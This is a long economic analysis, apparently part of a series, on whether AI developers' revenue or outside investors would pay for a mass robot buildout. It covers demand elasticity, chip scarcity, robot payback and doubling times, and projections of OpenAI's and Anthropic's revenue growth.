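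A single company that controlled all the world's AI could avoid the worst of this by selling less, as oil producers do when they restrict output to keep prices up. Competing developers can't easily do the same, because each gains by selling more at the going price, even when all would be better off if they all sold less. The low-elasticity result therefore depends on competition as well as abundance.

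Epoch AI, which thinks a high elasticity is more likely, also fitted its formula to US data from before and during the pandemic and got an elasticity of 12.9. It warned against taking the exact number seriously, because the model wasn't very robust and used only US data since 2008.

US output doubles in Epoch AI's low-elasticity case, which would mean growth of more than 7% a year if spread over a decade. It increases tenfold in the high-elasticity case, which would mean more than 25% a year over the same period. Epoch AI thinks even a hundredfold expansion is possible, partly because AI could speed up research, an effect its formula leaves out. Each of these outcomes requires 100 to 1,000 times as much remote work as the economy has now.

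The elasticity may also change over time. A construction company can't replace site workers with better planning next week, but over ten years it could redesign its buildings to need much less labour on site. If that is typical, the elasticity would be lowest in the first years after AI automates office work, which is also when developers would need the money for robots. A high long-run elasticity is therefore only partly reassuring.

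### Scarce chips

Cognitive work can become abundant only if there are enough chips to run the AI. Suppose a model could do almost any office job, but the world had enough chips for only a few million copies. Employers would bid up the price of those copies until it was close to what the work was worth to them. AI companies could then collect a much larger share of the value than they do now, when many customers pay far less than the service is worth to them.

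Real abundance would require an enormous amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that ten billion digital workers running continuously would need the equivalent of about 250 million H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip. This assumes that each worker needs 10^14 calculations per second and that the chips run at maximum efficiency. The largest known AI data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, so the world would need over 160 data centres of that size. There could still be many AI workers fairly soon. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents if they run on cheap models.

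Chips are currently scarce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand still exceeds supply, and Patel noted in a June 2026 interview that an H100 cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. He thought the price had risen because smarter models make an hour of computing more valuable. The price of an answer can still fall steeply, because newer models can produce many more answers of the same quality in that hour.

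A chip shortage helps whoever owns the chips, which often isn't the AI developer. In Nolan's account of Anthropic's filing, computing bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. A developer that locked in low prices years ago can keep the difference when the price of AI rises, but one that rents at today's prices passes much of the gain to the chips' owner. A shortage also doesn't protect a developer from open-weight models, since hosts can run those on the same chips, so the developer can charge extra only for what its own model does better.

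High chip prices also pay for new chip factories and encourage engineers to get more out of existing hardware. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand has to grow at least as fast as supply to keep prices up. It has so far, but it would have to keep doing so for years before developers could count on scarcity to fund a robot buildout.

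### Will people keep finding new uses for AI?

Developers could also escape falling prices if cheap cognitive work led to products that nobody can buy today. Patel discussed this in the same June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas (Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago) and Phil Trammell (Epoch AI and Stanford). The interview was about how much of the economy's income will go to workers and how much to the owners of capital such as machines and data centres.

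Imas described how human work could keep a large share. As machines make more of the same goods, people may have enough of them. Their spending would then move to what he calls the relational sector, where customers value having a person involved. A doctor might leave the paperwork and most of the diagnosis to AI but still deliver the news and comfort the patient.

Imas described an experiment in which people paid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, buyers valued a human-made print much more highly than an AI-made one. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, but the price of the AI-made print didn't change. Imas thinks buyers already treat AI art as a commodity. He called all this a scenario, because economists have very little data on what people would pay to keep a human involved.

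Trammell's central prediction is that machines will take a growing share because they will keep making new kinds of goods. He imagined someone in medieval Mongolia predicting the effects of automation. Considering only the goods of the time, that person might expect people to tire of horses, yogurt and yurts and spend all their money on singers. People did become far richer, but they spent the money on a huge range of new things, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

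The history of computing gives the pessimists some support. Moore's law is the observation that computing power rapidly becomes cheaper. Besides the usual success story, Trammell offered a gloomy version in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it. Patel cited research by the economist Chad Jones showing that computing's share of the economy had been falling, even though the number of transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, had grown at least a trillion-fold. Patel suggested that AI might be reversing this, since chips had become more expensive to rent. Imas agreed that demand could keep up if people found new uses for computing, and called the number of such uses "the ultimate question".

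Patel and Trammell also raised the possibility that some very rich people will never feel they have enough. These people would save more than others and keep investing in machines, so over time they would own a larger share of the world's wealth and their preferences would count for more. Imas replied that the great industrialists of the past eventually spent their fortunes or built libraries. Patel answered that they did so because they were going to die, and that this might change if people lived much longer.

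Trammell's examples make it fairly safe to expect demand for new goods in general. They don't show that people will pay much more for computing, which is what developers sell, and the long decline that Patel cited is a reason not to assume it. AI developers could also miss out if nearly all income goes to capital, because most of it might go to the owners of chips, robots or land.

Imas used electricity and social media to illustrate two ways the money from AI could be divided. Electricity transformed the economy, but its users kept most of the benefit and the power companies stayed fairly ordinary businesses. Social media was also widely used, but the platforms kept the profits. Imas thought the outcome for AI would depend largely on open models. If open models stay six to nine months behind the best closed models, everyone will have almost the same technology soon after the closed models'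 developers do.

Patel said he hoped AI would turn out like electricity because that would spread the benefits more widely. Trammell warned that fierce competition would make it harder for a leading company to slow down for safety. He added that a company could keep a large lead without concentrating wealth, as long as many people owned its shares. If AI does turn out like electricity, the companies that use AI will hold most of the money for robots, and developers will be minor investors at best.

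## The view that investors and the robots' own earnings will pay

If a robot could earn back its price in a few months, AI developers wouldn't have to pay for a robot buildout. Carmakers, warehouse owners and pension funds would all want robots, and each robot's earnings would help buy the next. On this view, AI revenue is at most seed money, and it hardly matters how much of the value of automated office work developers keep.

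The argument gets stronger as developers' prospects get worse. In the low-elasticity case above, the worst one for developers, income from physical work almost tripled, so a robot that could replace a $30-an-hour worker today would then replace one who costs nearly $90 an hour.

### How quickly a robot could earn back its price

In 2023, Shulman told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that a factory worker can earn $50,000 a year, while a robot that matched the best workers and worked around the clock could produce a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work. By his rough estimate, such a robot would pay for itself in "some months" if it cost $50,000.

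Forethought started from the $40,000 a year that American manual workers earn. It assumed that a robot would work three times as many hours and, with AI directing it, get twice as much done per hour. The robot would then do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in about five months.

Binder gives the shortest payback time, six weeks, for a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker. The technical version of his argument, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, assumes the robot works all 8,760 hours of the year, which comes to about $260,000 in wages. He considers this figure conservative because employers also pay for benefits, breaks, management and safety.

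Agility Robotics, an American company preparing to list on the stock market, has published a similar calculation for the next version of its humanoid robot, Digit. According to Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), the company expects a $200,000 Digit to pay for itself in about 1.1 years if it works 120 hours a week, replacing workers who cost $30.50 an hour.

| Estimate | Price of the robot | Value of a year's work | Payback time |
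|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, 2023 | $50,000 | A few hundred thousand dollars | Some months |
| Forethought, 2025 | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months |
| Binder, 2026 | $30,000 | $260,000 | 6 weeks |
| Agility Robotics, 2026 | $200,000 | About $190,000 | 1.1 years |

Most of the gap between Binder's and Forethought's payback times comes from the robot's price. At $100,000, Binder's robot would take about four and a half months to pay for itself. His $30,000 price assumes mass production, and he estimates that today's humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

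The three forecasts leave out the costs of maintenance and installation, and they assume that the robot has useful work to do at night and on weekends. If Binder's robot worked a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, it would earn $60,000 and take six months to pay for itself.

These assumptions matter a lot for Agility's more expensive robot. Agility's payback estimate of 1.1 years leaves out $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. With those included, payback takes about 1.4 years. If the robot worked only 40 hours a week, it would take about eight years, which is longer than the five years Agility assumes the robot will last. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, found a similar gap in a public filing, where a robot's real cost was about $51 an hour on a single shift.

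### Why robots would take longer to double

Payback time depends on wages, because the robot's owner saves on wages. Doubling time is how long the robots, their factories and their suppliers would need to produce a second set of everything. Shulman told Patel that the two times would diverge.

The main reason is the cost of factories. A robot's price today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner expects to use the factory for about ten years. An industry doubling within a year would need a second factory and would have to pay for most of it out of one year's production. Shulman estimated that this could raise capital costs tenfold. He thought that larger scale, better designs and cheap AI management could offset the increase, and still expected the number of robots to double in less than a year.

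Shulman used chip factories as an example a year later, in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). The chipmaker TSMC had about $70 billion in revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion in plant and equipment. To pay for a second set of factories from one year's sales, it would have to charge far more. Shulman thought buyers could afford the higher prices, because a $30,000 chip doing the work of a $100-an-hour professional would earn back its price in 300 hours.

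Forethought made the same adjustment and got a longer doubling time. Doubling the number of robots in five months would require building new factories in weeks, when they now take a year or two. At a doubling time of two years, this problem largely goes away. Each robot would have earned nearly five times its price by then, while the factory cost per robot would be about five times what it is now. Forethought then shortened its estimate to about a year, assuming that human thinking accounts for half the cost of making a robot and that AI could do that thinking almost for free.

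Even a machine that took two years to pay for itself would be an excellent investment, since it would earn half its price every year. Including the factories in the calculation therefore weakens the case for a very fast buildout much more than it weakens the case that investors would fund one.

### Converting car factories

Shulman's plan for making the first large wave of robots doesn't need AI developers' money either. When he spoke to Patel, the industrial robot industry made hundreds of thousands of machines a year, while the car industry made over 60 million cars and took in more than $2 trillion. If car factories switched to making robots and produced the same total weight of machinery, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year, each weighing roughly 90 kilograms if a car weighs 1.5 tonnes. Carmakers could pay for the switch from their own sales and borrowing.

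His precedent was the Second World War, when American industry converted to military production over several years. This time AI would plan the conversion, and people wearing headsets would follow its instructions until there were enough robots to take over.

Weight is only a rough guide to what a factory can make, though. Shulman acknowledged that robots cost more per kilogram than cars, and he thought hands would be the scarcest part because companies make so few of them. A press that stamps car doors can't make finger joints. But even 1% of the output he described would be 10 million robots a year.

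### What Binder expects to run short

Binder expects a surge of investment because AI would remove the main limit on building factories. There is little point in doubling the number of factories now, since nobody would be available to work in them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out things. If robots could do the work, every new factory could have a full workforce and would cost little more to build than an ordinary one.

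Investors have much more money available than AI developers earn in revenue. According to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, about 13% of US GDP already goes into buildings, equipment and other physical capital each year. With a GDP of $30 trillion, that is $3.9 trillion. Investors could put $390 billion a year into robots by redirecting a tenth of it.

Binder estimated how fast an automated economy could grow, using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and data on the equipment each one uses. Making machinery takes steel, for example, and making steel takes ore, electricity and more machinery. He calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made. With 2017 production methods, output would double roughly every year. In Part 1, making robots and computing ten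 times as expensive only lengthened the doubling time to just over two years, so the price of robots matters surprisingly little once they can do all the work.

Getting to that point would be slower, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Investors would outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction workers. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. More people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted.

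In his model of the transition, machinery and metal production double within months, since the US makes so little of either compared with what rapid growth would need. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to grow, because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations take a lot of capital to build. Electricity output takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. Running every factory day and night cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four. The number of robots passes 20 million at around the same time.

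More money would not speed this up much. Once the economy is investing about 70% of its output, investing a larger share makes no difference, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster.

Binder also found that reusing existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. The US has about $50 trillion of such assets, but most are things like houses, shops and hospitals. This finding is easier to reconcile with Shulman's than it seems, because Binder was measuring electricity and Shulman was counting robots. A converted car factory could make large numbers of robots without adding to the power supply.

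Chips might be a bigger problem than Binder thinks. A reader of Part 1 argued that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips were too small a share of the capital needed, but said he hadn't studied the question in detail.

These shortages limit how much AI developers' money can add, because if there are only so many machine tools for sale, an extra $100 billion will mostly push up their price. But the shortages also make it more important to order early, since whoever orders first gets the tools, and developers may decide to order before other investors do.

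### When robots would overtake outside funding

A simple equation shows how long robots would need outside money. Let N be the number of robots, c the cost of one, e what it earns in a year after running costs, and q the share of those earnings that owners spend on more robots. F is the money that comes in from outside each year, such as AI developers' investment. The number of robots added each year is then:

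**N′ = F/c + (q·e/c)·N**

The first term is the robots bought with outside money, and the second is the robots bought with what existing robots earn. The second becomes larger than the first once:

**N = F/(q·e)**

Starting from no robots, this takes ln 2 × c/(q·e) years, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

The table is illustrative and assumes that outside funding is $300 billion a year, robots cost $30,000 each, and owners reinvest half of what their robots earn. The $300 billion is a generous figure, three times what developers would invest in the earlier illustration with revenue of $2 trillion.

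| Yearly net earnings per robot | Robots needed to overtake F | Time if robots never wear out | Time if 20% wear out each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 12 million | 10 months | 11 months |
| $15,000 | 40 million | 2.8 years | 3.6 years |
| $5,000 | 120 million | 8 years | Never |

In the bottom right-hand case, the number of robots stops growing at about 86 million. By then 17 million wear out every year. Outside money pays to replace 10 million of them, and the robots' own earnings pay to replace the other 7 million. If the outside money stopped, the number of robots would fall.

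The size of F doesn't affect how long the robots' earnings take to overtake it. If F were a tenth as large, there would be a tenth as many robots on that date. Reaching any particular number of robots would take longer, but less than ten times as long. If each robot earned $50,000 a year and none wore out, the first billion robots would take about 5.3 years with $300 billion a year of outside money and 8.1 years with $30 billion.

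Binder gets a similar result from an equation of the same form for the whole US economy. If investors put 13% of GDP a year into a fully automated sector, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, or about $30 billion, it doubles in about twelve, so cutting the outside money by more than 99% delays the doubling by only about seven years.

Both equations apply only if factories can supply whatever the money would buy. In the first year, $300 billion would buy 10 million robots at $30,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that making 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year would be plausible by 2030 if demand rose sharply (see Part 2). Developers might therefore have trouble spending the full $300 billion on robots.

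Investors also wouldn't buy robots in much the same cases where robots can't fund themselves. A robot that earns $5,000 a year while losing $6,000 in value is a bad purchase for anyone, including an AI developer. If it earned $9,000 a year, its annual return after that loss would be 10% of its price. That should be enough to attract investors, even though half its earnings wouldn't cover its replacement. The view therefore depends mainly on e, the amount a robot earns.

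### What the first robots would earn

The first useful robots may earn much less than these forecasts assume. *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that robots in car plants are still slower than human workers. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that humanoid shipments quadrupled this year but that most of the robots are in labs and showrooms, where they earn nothing from physical work.

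Robots can improve quickly once they start a job, but somebody has to pay for the improvement. Huxiu describes robots in a Chinese logistics centre that handled only about 100 items an hour at first. After six months of adjustments they reached 1,200, about as many as a skilled worker. The published figures don't include the cost of the engineers who made those adjustments.

In his debate with Cotra, Lee was more worried about repairs (Cotra and Lee). A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor will never pay for itself, however good its software is. His example was Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. When he saw them six years earlier, they seemed to work well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but thin profit margins and maintenance seem to have held it back.

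Humanoids also have to compete with simpler machines. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that factories have used computer-controlled arms with primitive hands for sixty years (Brooks). Lee thinks it will often be cheaper to bolt such a machine to the floor and pay a person to bring it parts, though that person's wage reduces what the machine saves.

Binder is less worried about robots' clumsy hands. He points out that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Lee partly agrees, since he thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the equipment around them. The disagreement is about reliability, which the forecasts of payback in weeks or months barely cover.

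### Falling rents

Even good robots would earn less as they became common. Twelve million robots working around the clock would work as many hours as about 50 million full-time workers, and 120 million robots would match about 500 million workers. Long before there were 120 million robots, factory owners could pay less than human wages for a robot's time, because robot owners would undercut one another.

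*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that, after full automation, robots and computing could replace a worker for about 8% of today's wage, which suggests how far rents might fall. At 8% of $30, a robot that never stops would earn $2.40 an hour, or about $21,000 a year. A $30,000 robot would then take about 17 months to earn back its price instead of six weeks, before any spending on repairs or computing. That is a good return if the robot lasts five years, but a poor one if it lasts two.

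Human workers could also bring rents down. Forethought estimates that AI-directed human labour might raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over. The estimate multiplies rough gains from more productive workers (2 times), better-run firms (3 times) and former office workers moving into manual jobs (2 times). If workers taking AI direction through headsets became that productive, a robot would have to be much better to be worth buying.

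These effects would come after any rise in wages for physical work that abundant office work might cause, so the first robots could earn more than today's wages suggest, and later ones much less. Early buyers would do best, which gives investors a reason to hurry.

### Will investors believe it?

A robot factory takes a year or two to build, and its owners have to pay for it before it sells anything. Lenders will provide that money only if they believe the robots will work and the rents will last. Huxiu found no customer that had published what it paid, how many useful hours it got, how often people had to step in and how much it saved. Agility's figure of 31,000 hours of work over five years comes from a model, not from a customer's records.

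Some investors are willing to pay anyway. Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026) reports that the robot maker Figure raised $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion after shipping about 150 robots. FANUC was worth about $36 billion at the time, with more than a million industrial robots installed and about $5.5 billion in yearly revenue. Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, thinks these investors are wasting their money. *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him calling Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

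Whether or not Brooks is right, Figure's fundraising is good evidence that investment can come well before earnings. It is weaker evidence that investment will come on a much larger scale, because $1 billion is tiny compared with the $300 billion a year in the illustration. Investors can afford to lose a billion on a long shot, but a bank or pension fund asked for a hundred times as much would want to see a factory where robots had earned back their cost. Binder acknowledges in Part 2 that there may be a delay before investors redirect their capital, but his model leaves it out.

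AI developers' retained earnings could matter most during that delay. A developer with its own cash doesn't have to persuade a lender, and it may know before outsiders do what its unreleased models can do with a robot. It could pay for the first factories and the months of adjustments, and accept that some of the factories would fail. If one clearly succeeded, other investors could copy it with far more money. A few tens of billions of dollars spent this way might bring the buildout forward by years, but the same amount spent a few years later would make little difference.

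Developers may still prefer to buy chips. Part 1 estimates that a server running human-level AI could replace over a hundred workers and pay for itself in about a week, compared with six weeks for a robot. Shulman also expected chips to pay for themselves faster than robots. As long as that holds, a developer seeking the best return would spend its surplus on more computing, and r in the funding identity would stay close to zero. It would have more reason to buy robots once it ran short of power stations or chip factories, which robots could help build.

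## How fast revenue has grown and where the trend leads

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to about $131 billion in autumn 2026. Even if their products had cost nothing to provide, that wouldn't have covered the $300 billion a year that developers put into robots in the illustration above. But if their revenue keeps growing at anything like that rate, $300 billion will soon be a modest part of it.

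Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year (You and Bye 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). But OpenAI tripled its annualized revenue in the year to August 2026, and Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The table combines You and Bye's totals for the two companies with figures published since. All amounts are reported.

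| Date | Company | Measure | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | Both | Run rate | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | Both | Run rate | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | Both | Run rate | $30 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Anthropic | Revenue in the quarter | $4.7 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Run rate | $47 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Anthropic | Revenue in the quarter | $11.6 billion |
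| August 2026 | Both | Run rate | $105 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | Revenue in the quarter | $17.0 billion |
| October 31, 2026 | Anthropic | Run rate | $81 billion |
| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | Run rate | About $50 billion |

The first-quarter figure comes from Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, and the May figure from Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI's run rate in November was roughly the same as two months earlier. Adding OpenAI's November figure to Anthropic's $81 billion therefore gives a reasonable total for the end of October, the $131 billion above.

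Combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. In the first months of 2026 it grew at about 7.5-fold a year. It then rose only 25% between August and the end of October, or about 2.4-fold a year if the gap was three months. You and Bye warn against taking growth rates over such short periods literally. Moving the August figure two weeks earlier or later would change the annual rate to about 2.1-fold or 2.9-fold. Growth has clearly slowed, but the rate would still be extraordinary in almost any other industry.

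Much of the slowdown happened at Anthropic. Nolan reports that its revenue grew 144% between the first and second quarters and 47% between the second and third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown to several models that people disliked and an impressive one from OpenAI, and mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter anyway. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and in October it did. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, calculates that the run rate rose 14% that month, from $71 billion to $81 billion. It had risen only about 9% in August and September combined.

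One good month is weak evidence, especially because Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and a month of subscription fees by 12. A busy October therefore raises the whole annualized figure. The calculation uses internal data that no outsider has verified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply.

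The $131 billion also combines revenue from the two companies even though they count sales through cloud providers differently. That difference was the reason for the $20 billion correction to OpenAI's revenue that Mills reported in October. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts OpenAI's share at roughly 20 cents of each dollar. If that share applied to all the sales behind the correction, customers were spending about $25 billion a year on OpenAI's models through cloud providers, and OpenAI was counting $5 billion of it.

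The difference in how the two companies count sales matters a lot when comparing them, but it has little effect on estimates of when revenue will reach trillions of dollars. Counting both companies' sales by Anthropic's method gives $151 billion, which would bring those dates forward by two months at the recent pace of growth. Even halving Anthropic's figure would delay them by only about five months.

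### From $131 billion to trillions

If revenue multiplies by g every year, the number of years it takes to reach a target is:

**t = ln(target/start)/ln(g)**

Greenblatt's $2 trillion is 15.3 times $131 billion. Revenue growing 2.4-fold a year would reach it in ln(15.3)/ln(2.4) = 2.73/0.875, or 3.1 years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The table shows the results for three constant rates of annual growth. Threefold growth would match 2024, and 2.4-fold growth is the recent pace. You and Bye would expect growth to slow to 1.5-fold as the companies mature, and then to the 20% to 30% a year of today's technology giants.

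In the last column, growth starts at the recent pace and then slows in the way Erdil thought most plausible for the AI industry. He expected the growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling of revenue, so each doubling would take 1.43 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 9.5 months, the fourth takes more than two years. All the dates are illustrative and are counted from the end of October 2026.

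| Target | 1.5-fold a year | 2.4-fold a year | 3-fold a year | Slowing from 2.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 5.0 years (late 2031) | 2.3 years (early 2029) | 1.9 years (autumn 2028) | 3.4 years (early 2030) |
| $2 trillion | 6.7 years (mid-2033) | 3.1 years (end of 2029) | 2.5 years (spring 2029) | 5.7 years (mid-2032) |
| $20 trillion | 12.4 years (early 2039) | 5.7 years (mid-2032) | 4.6 years (mid-2031) | 23 years (2049) |

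If revenue keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, developers would take less than three years to go from capturing a tenth of remote wages to capturing all of them. If growth slows as Erdil expected, they would take 17 years. How growth slows therefore affects the timing far more than the share of wages developers capture, and somewhat more than the size of the wage bill.

If revenue grew 1.5-fold a year, the two companies would be bringing in about $320 billion a year by the end of 2028 and $710 billion by the end of 2030. Even Amodei's slowest plausible scenario reaches the trillions by 2030, so he seems to assume that growth won't stay that low for long. If developers put $1 of every $20 of revenue into robots, as in the earlier illustration, they would be spending $50 billion a year on them by early 2029 at the recent pace of growth, or by late 2031 at 1.5-fold growth.

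None of the steady growth rates in the table can last very long. At 2.4-fold a year, the two companies' revenue would equal the world's current annual output by mid-2034. A similar calculation by You and Bye, which assumes revenue triples each year, gives about six years, though they call it very naive. Either growth slows before then, or AI will have changed the economy so much that today's output is no longer a useful comparison.

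### How the forecasts of 2025 have done

In April 2025 Erdil extrapolated NVIDIA's revenue growth, roughly one doubling a year, and estimated that revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years, in 2032 or 2033. At the same rate, it would reach Greenblatt's target of $2 trillion in about four years, in 2029.

Eighteen months later, extrapolating the recent growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue gives mid-2032 and the end of 2029. The match is partly luck, because NVIDIA sells chips to many other companies and its revenue was already many times that of OpenAI and Anthropic when Erdil wrote.

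Erdil expected the wait to be longer than his extrapolation implied, though, and his median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years. NVIDIA's annualized revenue had been rising almost linearly since early 2023, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion. He thought that was much too pessimistic, but said he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept doubling every year for eight years. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue has doubled more than four times since the start of 2025.

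Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. In March 2025, Todd himself underestimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, although many readers had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

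Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about progress. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. But they seem to have been too cautious about their own revenue. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for revenue to grow about 2.2-fold in 2026 and that Anthropic projected fourfold growth at most. By the end of October, OpenAI had already grown about 2.4-fold and Anthropic ninefold, measured by run rate.

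An apparent slowdown has also been a false alarm before. Epoch AI fitted a curve to Anthropic's revenue and found weak evidence that after July 2025 growth had dropped from tenfold to sevenfold a year. At the slower rate, Anthropic would have caught up with OpenAI in December 2026. Instead, Anthropic more than tripled its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and by the end of July it was ahead by more than $20 billion.

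At least one forecast was too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, described AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later raised this to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of data up to July 2026.

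Recent experience favours people who expected fast growth, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the forecasts that Todd scored cover the same 18 months, and many of the forecasters probably underestimated how quickly AI agents would become good at programming, so their errors aren't independent reasons to expect another surprise.

### What happened to the internet

Erdil's main example of a sudden slowdown was the internet. By his figures, internet companies' total revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. After the dotcom crash, growth became about ten times slower. Total revenue is still below $10 trillion, so after inflation it has doubled at most twice more in a quarter of a century.

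This is a much bigger problem for the $20 trillion target than for the $2 trillion one. The $800 billion that internet companies earned in 2000 would be roughly $1.5 trillion in today's money. If AI revenue followed the same path, it would grow fast until it was nearly as large as Greenblatt had in mind, and then take decades to grow the rest of the way. Developers would still have plenty of revenue to invest.

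AI revenue growth could slow much earlier. If it dropped to 10% a year tomorrow, OpenAI and Anthropic would need almost 29 years to reach $2 trillion.

Erdil thinks AI might escape the internet's fate altogether, because widespread automation would enlarge the economy that pays for it. But he expects this to speed up growth only once AI has automated much of the economy. That is rather late for the funding claim, under which developers buy the first robots before then.

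### Signs of saturation

Growth would also slow if customers already had most of the AI they wanted. OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026 and then stopped growing. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that insiders attributed this to customers not spending more on its products. By the end of November, annualized revenue was about 20% lower than the company had hoped.

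Some of those customers probably went to competitors. Forlini reports that several early testers disliked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2, and that one recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate in October, while OpenAI's barely moved. Google has also been gaining customers, and their spending isn't included in the two companies' combined total. You and Bye cite an estimate of about $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June, so that total leaves out a good deal of the market. OpenAI's bad autumn is therefore better evidence of competition than of market saturation.

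Anthropic's customer figures are more worrying. Rijo reports that its net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Anthropic's total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If the retention figure covers all its customers, those it already had a year earlier brought in nearly three-quarters of its third-quarter revenue. A company that raised its spending from $1 million to $9 million can't easily multiply it by nine again, because next year's bill would be $81 million.

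New customers could take over as the source of growth. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900, according to Ehsan. But some of the increase must come from existing customers who used to spend less, so it overstates how many new customers arrived.

Williams thinks demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may be nearing saturation. Anthropic's fourth-quarter results should help settle this. If October was the start of a new surge, the poor third quarter was mostly due to weak models and summer holidays. If it was only a rebound, growth may already be close to the 1.5-fold rate in the table.

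### Does coding revenue predict the rest?

Even if programmers keep buying more AI, accountants and lawyers may not increase their purchases as quickly. You and Bye suggest that growth may have accelerated in 2026 because coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest catalyst of Anthropic's growth, with a run rate that had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026. That was about a tenth to a quarter of Anthropic's total at the time. Coding's full share was larger because other companies also pay Anthropic to use Claude in their own coding tools.

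OpenAI's revenue followed a similar pattern. It was $28 million in 2022 and reached an annualized $1 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. You and Bye describe this pattern as a stack of S-curves. Each new ability brings a burst of sales growth that levels off as most of the likely customers adopt it, and total revenue keeps rising only if another burst begins in time. The next burst might come from agents that can handle large projects or agents that do office work other than programming.

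Suppose programmers earn 5% of the $20 trillion paid for remote work, or $1 trillion a year. If AI did all of their present work at Amodei's price of 20% of their pay, customers would spend $200 billion a year on it. OpenAI and Anthropic already take in $131 billion from all their products, so by this rough calculation, coding revenue could reach that limit within a year or two at the recent pace.

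People might buy far more software if it were cheaper, though. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, the formula used earlier for customers' spending gives $2.2 trillion a year for programming alone. Nobody knows the real elasticity, so programming could supply either a tenth of Greenblatt's $2 trillion or slightly more than all of it.

Coding is also an unusually easy market for AI because it gives the fast, safe feedback that Shulman described. A lawyer who uses AI to draft a contract may not learn that a clause was wrong until somebody sues. Programmers are also used to trying new tools, while other professions may take longer to trust them.

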